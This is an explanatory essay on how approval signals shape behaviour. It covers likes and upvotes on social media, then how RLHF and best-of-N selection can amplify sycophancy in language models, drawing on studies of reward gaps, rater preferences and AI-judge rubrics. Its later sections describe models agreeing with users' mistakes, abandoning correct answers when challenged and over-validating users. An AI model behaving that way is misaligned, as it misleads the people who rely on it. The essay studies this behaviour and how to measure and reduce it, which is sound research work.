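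The 14% and the 82% come from different people, years and methods, so news trends may not explain the whole gap. Adelani and colleagues also consider their figures lower bounds, because mistakes in sorting tweets into topics would hide some of the effect. But their simulation is a good reason to distrust the higher figures. Most people seem to post mainly about what already interests them, and feedback makes a small difference for a minority.

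### Do authors learn to write better?

Some Reddit moderators give upvotes and awards, hoping to encourage good posts. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 2020 to find out whether this works. A post's score combines its upvotes and downvotes. The researchers compared users whose post had scored in the top quarter for its subreddit with similar users whose post had scored in the bottom half, and followed both groups for two weeks before and after the post.

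After a high-scoring post, Reddit authors' later posts scored 57% higher than the comparison group's record would predict. The authors also posted 2.2% more a day, and moderators removed their posts 2.6% less often. The 57% difference is only 0.14 standard deviations, because Reddit scores vary so much. It may also have causes other than the upvotes, since an author may already have been improving or may have found a subject that was coming into fashion.

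Lambert and colleagues found that people's later posts were very slightly less similar (0.34%) to the post that had earned them upvotes, so they did not simply repeat what had succeeded. They may have learned something general about what their community likes, or the community may have warmed to them.

In an earlier study, *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tried to separate the quality of writing from the popularity of the writer. They used 42 million comments from four news sites where readers vote comments up or down. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and treated the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired users with similar records who had written equally good comments by this measure, but where one had received a high share of upvotes and the other a low share.

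The downvoted users' next three comments were worse, and the upvoted users' comments showed no consistent improvement. Readers also rated the downvoted users' later comments lower than their wording would predict. On CNN's site, the share of upvotes on later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points below the prediction. In the following week, the downvoted users became more likely to downvote other people.

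This is the opposite of what should happen if downvotes work as punishment, and the changes in posting frequency don't fit that idea either. Users posted 30% more often after a negative reception and 20% more often after a positive one, while those who got no votes posted 15% less. Perhaps the reward for commenting is attention, which a downvote also supplies. Or perhaps people in an argument get downvoted and keep replying more angrily. Cheng and colleagues doubt that arguments are the whole explanation, because the decline carried over into other threads.

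The way users were matched could also explain part of the decline. A weak writer who produces one decent comment will usually do worse next time, whatever votes the comment gets, and matching people on the quality of a single comment tends to select such comments. The researchers reduced this problem by also matching users on their past votes. But their measure of quality explained only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings, so the paired users may still have differed. The evidence that downvotes fail to improve people's writing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make it worse.

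### Giving approval at random

Random assignment avoids these matching problems. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) gave Reddit's Gold Award to randomly chosen posts by 905 users over two months. Gold was a badge that users paid to give each other, and the recipients did not know who had sent it. They then posted more often and wrote longer posts, and their new posts were more similar to the awarded ones. The effects were largest among newer members. This is the most direct evidence that approval changes what people write. Lambert and colleagues also found that posts written after a gold award were slightly more like the awarded post, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

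A later experiment on Reddit tested whether people do more of what others praise them for. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of them an award with a short message, leaving the rest as controls. The message came from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. It praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Over the next 12 hours, people praised for logic did not write more analytically, and those praised for empathy or integrity did not use more emotional or moral language. The awards did not increase posting either.

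But only 545 people had written enough for the language analysis, between 50 and 68 in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reddit had also replaced its award system since the earlier experiment, and people may take a signed message from a stranger more as an invitation to chat than as approval. Many people whose awards seemed to come from a person did write back to say thank you. The experiment casts some doubt on the earlier result but doesn't overturn it.

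The largest of these field experiments used ordinary upvotes on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave new questions zero, one or two upvotes and followed 22,856 of the people who had asked them. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the upvoted users had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, a relative increase of 6.3%. Upvoted users were also more likely to answer someone else's question (18.4% compared with 16.3%, a relative increase of 12.9%). A second upvote had no detectable additional effect.

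Wachs and colleagues found that an upvote on a question increased answering more than asking, although a learner that repeats rewarded actions should mostly ask more questions. The effect on answering also lasted longer. It was still 6.4% after 12 weeks, when the effect on asking had faded to almost nothing. One reason is that an upvote moves a question up the site's rankings, so somebody is more likely to answer it. People who received help may then have felt more inclined to give it, or may have come to feel part of the community. The researchers estimate that getting an answer could explain up to 65% of the effect on answering, but no more than 20% of the effect on asking. They did not measure the content or quality of the posts.

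*Good Question!* also describes an independent experiment by Jiang (2025), in which upvotes on answers led active users to write 15% more answers but no more questions. That result looks much more like simple reinforcement. The effects in *Good Question!* itself are less certain than its sample size suggests, because more questions disappeared from the control group than from the upvoted groups. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing questions, the effects of a single upvote remain, but the combined effects of one and two upvotes on asking and on answering could each be zero.

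Experiments that hide likes would usefully complement those that add them. Lambert and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether visible counts harm well-being, but that is a separate question from whether counts change what people post. Researchers could hide counts from a random group of users and compare that group's posts with everyone else's over several months. This could reveal drift in content, as well as help to separate habit from reward in the timing of posts. If likes had led the woman to post more garden pictures, she should gradually return to posting her cooking once the counts were hidden.

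### Expression, belief and ranking

Even if likes make people express more outrage, they may not make people angrier. Brady and colleagues could measure only what users wrote, not what they felt. Someone who learns that outrage gets likes might come to feel more of it or just exaggerate a mild annoyance. The researchers suggest that real outrage may tire people out even as they keep expressing it. Readers would then overestimate how angry others are, and newcomers could spread the exaggeration through norm learning, by copying a level of anger that few people feel. To find out whether beliefs change too, researchers would have to question people privately before and after a change in feedback.

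Likes are also an imperfect guide to what an audience thinks, because only people who see a post can like it. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) added random votes to Reddit posts. Upvotes raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made it 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, while downvotes cut the final score by 5%. Early luck can therefore lead two equally good posts to earn quite different amounts of approval.

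A ranking algorithm can also consistently favour one kind of post. Suppose a platform shows the woman's garden picture to 200 people and 10% of them like it, so she gets 20 likes. She then posts a complaint about her neighbour's hedge. Because the complaint starts an argument, the platform shows it to 1,000 people. Only 4% like it, but that gives her 40 likes. If she learns from the number of likes, she will complain more, even though people who saw the garden picture were more than twice as likely to like it. Brady and colleagues point out that a company can influence moral expression in this way without intending to, by designing its newsfeed to increase engagement.

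## How can training on human preferences make a model more agreeable?

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. They are mistaken. Suppose that before preference-based fine-tuning, the model agrees with them in 30% of its answers and corrects them in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward model scores every agreeing answer at 1.0 and every correction at 0.5. Fine-tuning will then make the model agree more often, and a formula from Shapira and colleagues gives the size of the increase.

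### Reweighting the base policy

Training maximises the mean reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. For a single prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is an answer, π_base(y) is its probability under the base policy, r(y) is its reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of exp(β × r(y)) over the base policy's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

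To see why no policy does better, rearrange the formula so that it gives the reward: r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + log Z]. Putting this into the training goal shows what any other policy, q, would achieve:

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL divergence of q from π

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and π are identical, so π scores highest.

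Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, exp(βr), and rescales the results. With β at 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of 2.72 and a correction has a weight of 1.65. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.815 for agreement and 1.154 for correction, so agreement now makes up 0.815/(0.815 + 1.154), or 41%, of the answers. This share rises to 54% with β at 2 and 76% with β at 4. A quicker way to get the same results is to multiply the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.5), where 0.5 is the reward gap, the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections.

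This training succeeds by the raters' standard. The mean reward rises from 0.65 under the base policy to 0.88 with β at 4, but the user also gets the wrong answer more often.

### When does a behaviour increase?

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any behaviour, not only agreement. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and write w(y) for the weight exp(βr(y)). The proof takes only a few lines:

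- Under the base policy, the rate of agreement is the average of g.
- Under the trained policy, it is the average of g × w over the base policy's answers, divided by Z.
- The change is therefore (average of g × w − average of g × Z) / Z.

Since Z is the average of w, the part in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. That is the definition of covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So

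change in agreement = covariance of g and exp(βr) under the base policy / Z

In the muscle example with β at 1, the average of g × w is 0.815, and the product of the averages is 0.3 × 1.970 = 0.591. The covariance is 0.225, and dividing it by the average of w, 1.970, gives 0.114, the rise from 30% to 41%.

A behaviour can covary with reward even if raters don't care about it. If they reward only a friendly tone, and the model's agreeing answers are friendlier than its corrections, agreement will still rise. The theorem would also apply to long answers or bulleted lists if those tended to get high rewards.

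Because an answer either agrees or doesn't, the covariance has a simpler form. If p is the base rate of agreement, m₁ the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of corrections, it equals p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀). When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

With β at 0.1, this predicts a rise of 1.05 percentage points in the muscle example, close to the exact figure of 1.06. Under weak pressure, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the model becomes more or less agreeable. As β increases further, agreement changes at a rate equal to the covariance of agreement and reward under the policy at that β. This has the same form as the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection.

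### Confident models and rare answers

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that correctly answers 99% of the time that muscle does not turn into fat, whatever the user thinks, will barely move under moderate pressure. The second column of percentages in the table below shows this case, with the same rewards as before.

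| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% | Agreement, starting from 30%, with a few outstanding corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% | 3% |

Enough pressure would still make a confident model agreeable, though. With β at 10, the model that started at 1% would agree 60% of the time. Only a model that never agreed before training would be safe at any pressure, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

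The last column shows how a few answers with very high rewards can make agreement fall instead of rise. Corrections still earn 0.5 on average, but 95% of them earn 0.4 and the other 5%, which might be unusually clear and kind, earn 2.4. The reward gap is the same as before, and with β at 1 agreement still rises. But the weights grow exponentially, so at higher pressure the outstanding corrections outweigh all the other answers, and agreement falls almost to nothing. Likewise, if a few agreeing answers earn extreme rewards, strong pressure can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections earn more on average. The average gap therefore predicts the effect of light training more reliably than the effect of heavy training.

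### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection leads to much the same result without any training. In the original muscle example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the system returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections, which has probability 0.7 to the power N. The system therefore agrees 51% of the time when N is 2, 76% when N is 4 and 94% when N is 8.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version, in which the change in any behaviour is N times the covariance between that behaviour and U^(N−1). U is an answer's rank, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. As N grows, only answers near the top keep much weight.

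Selection uses ranks, so the size of the gap matters less than it does in training. If agreeing answers scored 0.505 and corrections 0.5, best-of-4 would still return agreement 76% of the time, whereas training with β at 4 would raise agreement only from 30% to 30.4%. Real scores vary within each kind of answer, which would obscure a gap this small, but a small, consistent preference can still have a large effect on selection.

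### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies the gap in reward between agreeing answers and corrections, but the gap has to come from the raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing answer and one correction, show directly which kind raters prefer. In other pairs, both answers are of the same kind.

For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds. They call the average over all such pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair are the difference between the two scores, so if the formula describes the raters correctly, the average equals the reward gap. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed pairs. A modest preference for agreement can therefore more than double the rate of agreement once β reaches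 4, though whether raters have that preference is an empirical question.

Counting wins can give the wrong sign for the gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the fawning ones, so the weighted average is about −0.09. Training on these preferences at low pressure would make the model slightly less agreeable, because raters dislike fawning far more than they like tact.

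The Bradley-Terry formula may also fail to describe the raters, because their choices may not fit any single set of scores. For example, they may prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the bias statistic is +0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. If every preference probability, both true and predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap is at most 0.22 below the bias statistic. Raters with a bias of 0.5 would then produce a reward gap of at least 0.28.

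This bias favours whatever the user believes, whichever side of a debate they are on. Raters could reward a model for agreeing with a climate sceptic and also for agreeing with a climate activist. A company would not remove the bias by balancing its prompts between political views, because raters could still favour agreement with the user in both halves of the data.

### Do real reward models have such a gap?

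Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, as in the muscle example, which comes from their paper. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has just given. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. They then scored all 128 with openly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

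Corrections usually earned more reward, but for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, responses that confirmed an error earned more on average than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The instructions could have produced part of this gap. A model told to support the user may also write in a warmer or more assertive style, and a reward model may reward that style rather than the agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Also, not every prompt contains a real mistake. One printed example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

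The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had not been instructed to agree or correct. As predicted, agreement rose with N on the positive prompts and fell on the negative ones. This is partly to be expected, because the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to answers that another model gives naturally. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more than the version it started from, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about the cause.

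These reward models are small by current standards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five others, including the top model in a standard ranking, and found that sycophancy persists in them too.

### The smallest penalty that works

If the reward gap causes the problem, an engineer could subtract something from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest subtraction that stops training from increasing agreement. A penalty of λ lowers the average weight of agreeing answers from m₁ to m₁ × exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its base rate when this equals m₀, so

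λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already below m₀, no penalty is needed. In the muscle example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is exp(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 at every level of pressure. This penalty exactly cancels the gap, so the model still agrees 30% of the time.

This policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that agree no more than the base policy does. It changes the balance between agreeing answers and corrections but keeps the relative probabilities that training produced within each kind. If raters have taught the model to explain its corrections more clearly, it keeps that improvement. It also keeps any sycophancy the base policy had, since the penalty holds agreement at 30% rather than pushing it towards zero. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing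 on average across prompts.

The penalty depends on a detector that can identify answers that endorse false beliefs. If the detector cannot distinguish false beliefs from true ones, it will penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. If it misses some agreement, training will favour the kind it misses. Suppose a fifth of the agreeing answers in the muscle example endorse the mistake only by implication and escape the 0.5 penalty. With β at 4, these answers grow from 6% of all answers to 32%, and overall agreement rises from 30% to 49%. Agreement as measured by the detector would meanwhile fall from 24% to 17%.

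Sycophancy has proved difficult to detect reliably. Fein and colleagues looked for directions in a reward model's internal activity that correspond to particular biases, then removed them. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not work well for sycophancy, which they classify as a complex bias that depends on context and overlaps with real signs of quality. But a simple detector did help in a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, cited by Shapira and colleagues. Subtracting an agreement signal, read from a model's internal activity, reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

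A grader who sees only one answer cannot tell whether agreement is sycophantic or a sincere judgement. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that takes more computation. It removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates new answers and checks whether the substance changes. If the model says that muscle turns into fat when the user has suggested it, but not otherwise, the method counts that as sycophancy.

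Researchers built a reward from separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and estimated the weight of each from rankings of answers. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training, which is good evidence that a penalty can work in practice. The rankings came from AI models that followed a written set of principles, so a reward can favour sycophancy even without human raters.

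### Too much pressure on an imperfect reward

Shapira and colleagues' theorems describe an ideal version of RLHF, and real training meets none of its conditions. In the ideal version, the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern in them, training reaches the exact optimum, and the answers to one prompt can change without affecting the answers to any other.

Researchers had studied the effects of an imperfect reward model several years earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept climbing. For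 best-of-N selection, the gold reward followed the curve

d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks when d equals a/(2b). The researchers fitted it to values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and continue to reward length when the answers have become absurdly long. In their experiments, the KL penalty did not prevent this. It had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

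*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In its theory, the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about 7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak improvement closely followed this pattern, both for best-of-N selection and for the exponential reweighting in Shapira and colleagues' formula.

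Over-optimisation and the amplification of sycophancy are different problems. Over-optimisation happens because the reward model's scores differ from the raters' judgements, and collecting more comparisons from the raters reduces it. Sycophancy can grow even when the reward model matches the raters perfectly, as in the muscle example, where the raters' approval and the rate of agreement rise together. More data from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of their bias. Gao and colleagues recognised that their experiments left out this kind of failure, in which raters' choices differ from what people actually want.

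### When the comparisons look neutral

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one comparison can change its behaviour on an unrelated question. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example of this in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation.

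They then looked for the bias that Shapira and colleagues' account requires, and did not find it. An AI judge scored every pair in the preference data for agreement with the user. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

The increase seems to come from which model wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers had simply labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's. In the same test, the large model gave way to users more than 20 times as often as the small one. Almost none of the pairs showed a user objecting to an answer, but the trained model seems to have learned to behave more like the large model in general, which included giving way. The rate of giving way was 35% after training on these pairs alone, and 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers counted as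 better.

This is consistent with the covariance result, which holds for whatever reward the training implicitly uses. But it undermines the idea that you can predict a reward gap on a given kind of prompt by inspecting comparisons of that kind. It is also a poor example of the effect of human approval, because no person chose between the large model's answers and the small model's.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open model families at each stage of training for three behaviors: giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and validating users who ask for personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in another four and left one unchanged.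 Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models were trained on example answers. On the personal-advice test, for instance, scores rose from 41–53% in the raw models to 75–84% after this training.

The theory would predict a mixture of rises and falls if the reward gap is positive in some settings and negative in others. The small average is harder to interpret, because the results depend heavily on the test. Both teams examined the same stage of OLMo 3's training and measured how often it abandoned correct answers. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and brief objections, and found a rise of 20 points. Yang and colleagues used questions about mathematics and medicine and increasingly forceful rebuttals, and found a rise of 3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%.

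Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example answers were written by larger models that had already been through preference training. Human approval may therefore have influenced the smaller models before their own preference training began. Researchers cannot tell how much from the public data, because the companies behind the larger models have not released their training recipes.

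## Do the people who rate answers really prefer agreement?

In Shapira and colleagues' account, training only amplifies a bias already in raters' choices, so whether human approval explains sycophancy depends on whether raters prefer agreement. Researchers have tested this explanation by re-examining those choices.

### The original evidence

The explanation comes mostly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but later papers still cite its analysis as the reason to blame human feedback for sycophancy.

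They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, in which each feature raises or lowers the log-odds that a rater chooses an answer by a fixed amount. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each answer's score broken into parts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

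Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed the probability that raters chose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. An answer that agrees with a mistaken user matches their beliefs but is less truthful than a correction, so the regression doesn't show which of the two raters would choose.

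Sharma and colleagues therefore tested that choice with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the raters saw unusually persuasive errors. Crowdworkers usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they were not allowed to look anything up. Some of them probably chose the false answer because it convinced them, not because they preferred agreement. Fact-checking tools would help raters who were convinced by a false answer, but not necessarily those who prefer agreement.

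The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive error above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it still scored the error higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Optimising against this reward model led to less repetition of users' mistakes under best-of-N selection, but more during reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues noted that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause, which is a weaker claim than the popular version of their finding.

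### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used an AI model as a grader to separate agreement that raters should reward from agreement that they shouldn't. The grader finds each claim in the user's message and gives it one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the response's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A response counts as unwarranted agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

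The team applied it to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, the public voting site Chatbot Arena and the international dataset Community Alignment. For each pair of answers, they recorded whether the preferred one was more agreeable, less agreeable or neither. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
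|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters in all three datasets tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, but often when the user was right. The last row is a harder test because it covers moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged plainly wrong. On these claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

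Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted unwarranted agreement on its own. In HH-RLHF, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 8.8% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. They take these small differences as evidence against the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

The differences are small partly because both answers got the same verdict in at least 80% of pairs, which reveals little about this preference. When exactly one answer contained unwarranted agreement, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Suppose a reward model learned these preferences exactly and applied them to the user who thinks muscle turns into fat. With β at 4, agreement would rise from 30% to about 60% with HH-RLHF's preferences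 and 50% with Chatbot Arena's, but only to 31% with Community Alignment's. The calculation is rough because the answers in a pair also differ in length, detail and tone. Still, a preference that looks negligible across all pairs could have a large effect under strong optimisation.

The grader's mistakes add uncertainty. When the team tried two other AI models as graders, any two of the three gave the same verdict on whether a response contained unwarranted agreement only 71 to 78% of the time. The overall gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, so its direction looks secure. Random grading errors would pull the percentages reported above towards 50%, so the true preference for unwarranted agreement could be somewhat stronger than measured.

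Raters more clearly disliked being contradicted when they were right. In Chatbot Arena, when exactly one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other answer about 74% of the time. That preference is sensible, but a model trained on many such comparisons may learn to challenge users less in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the raters' choices to test it.

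### The rater's role

The difference between +23.4% and −2.3% may come from what each project asked people to do. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks whether it was fair to read a partner's messages may be the one who read them, which would be a reason to like the answer that says yes. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the user. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest may have led people to judge the answers more as evaluators than as customers.

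Other evidence also suggests that having a stake in the answer affects which answers people prefer. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment had no personal stake, and they mostly chose the truthful answer. But Cheng (2025) and co-authors ran two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives, and found that participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want from an AI may differ from what they prefer while using it, so a survey in which people ask for honesty is weak evidence that they will reward it.

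The gap also varied with what the user seemed to want. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8% when the user was right and unwilling to hear criticism. It was −3.5% when the user was wrong but had invited criticism, so voters then slightly preferred the answer that challenged them. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3% against 7.8%), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9% against 12.5%). Perhaps real users want reassurance most when a lot depends on the answer, while people playing the role of a user become more careful, but the data can't confirm this.

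The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the rater's role is only one possible explanation. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who resist criticism. Community Alignment has more claims about the user's own character. The bias also appeared among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, whose gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1%, although this figure is based on only 375 comparisons. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers could show people the same pairs but randomly assign them different instructions. For example, some could be asked to choose as the user and others as an adviser who has to answer for the result.

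### Comfort and correction

Other research seems to give more reason to blame raters. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A model can protect it by comforting the user, hedging its advice, or accepting a doubtful premise without comment. This definition covers personal advice, where there is often no false statement to correct.

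The researchers compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest only ways of coping when the situation called for action. The published version, *ELEPHANT* (2026), also reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

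These results mostly concern a different behaviour from the one in the Meta study. One user in Cheng and colleagues' data asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. A model that calls the worry completely understandable is validating the user's feelings, but the user has made no false claim for it to correct. The two studies overlap most on accepting a bad premise, where their findings roughly agree. Cheng and colleagues found no difference between preferred and rejected answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found gaps of about 2 points or less, which a sample of 1,404 requests could easily miss.

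Raters therefore seem to reward warmth more consistently than they reward error. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is a fault depends on the case. Comfort helps someone anxious about making friends, but it can also replace advice the person needs. In *ELEPHANT*, models validated the user in 72% of answers to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 22% of human answers to the same requests. The researchers also gave models both sides of the same personal conflict, one at a time. In 48% of cases, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong, which is harder to defend as kindness.

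### Would AI judges do better?

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the problem. The judge has no self-image to protect, but someone still has to tell it what a good answer is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with about 3,600 values and groups of values drawn from real conversations with AI, and picked 20 that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. They had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each value. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that played it down.

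The team then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric. For every prompt, each copy wrote eight answers and an AI judge scored them. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the eight and less likely if it scored below. That average corresponds to the expected reward in a reward prediction error.

After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value gave unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test answers, and those trained on the opposite rubrics did so in 36.9%. The difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and about 3 after 1,000, so it might have kept growing with more training. For supportiveness, it reached 6 points. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so about a third of the average difference came from the opposite rubrics reducing unwarranted agreement.

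The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased unwarranted agreement and others, such as one for clinical precision, reduced it. An AI judge can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the judge's instructions. Developers can read and rewrite a rubric, unlike a crowdworker's tastes, but they have to notice that a pleasant word like "supportive" might mean never disagreeing.

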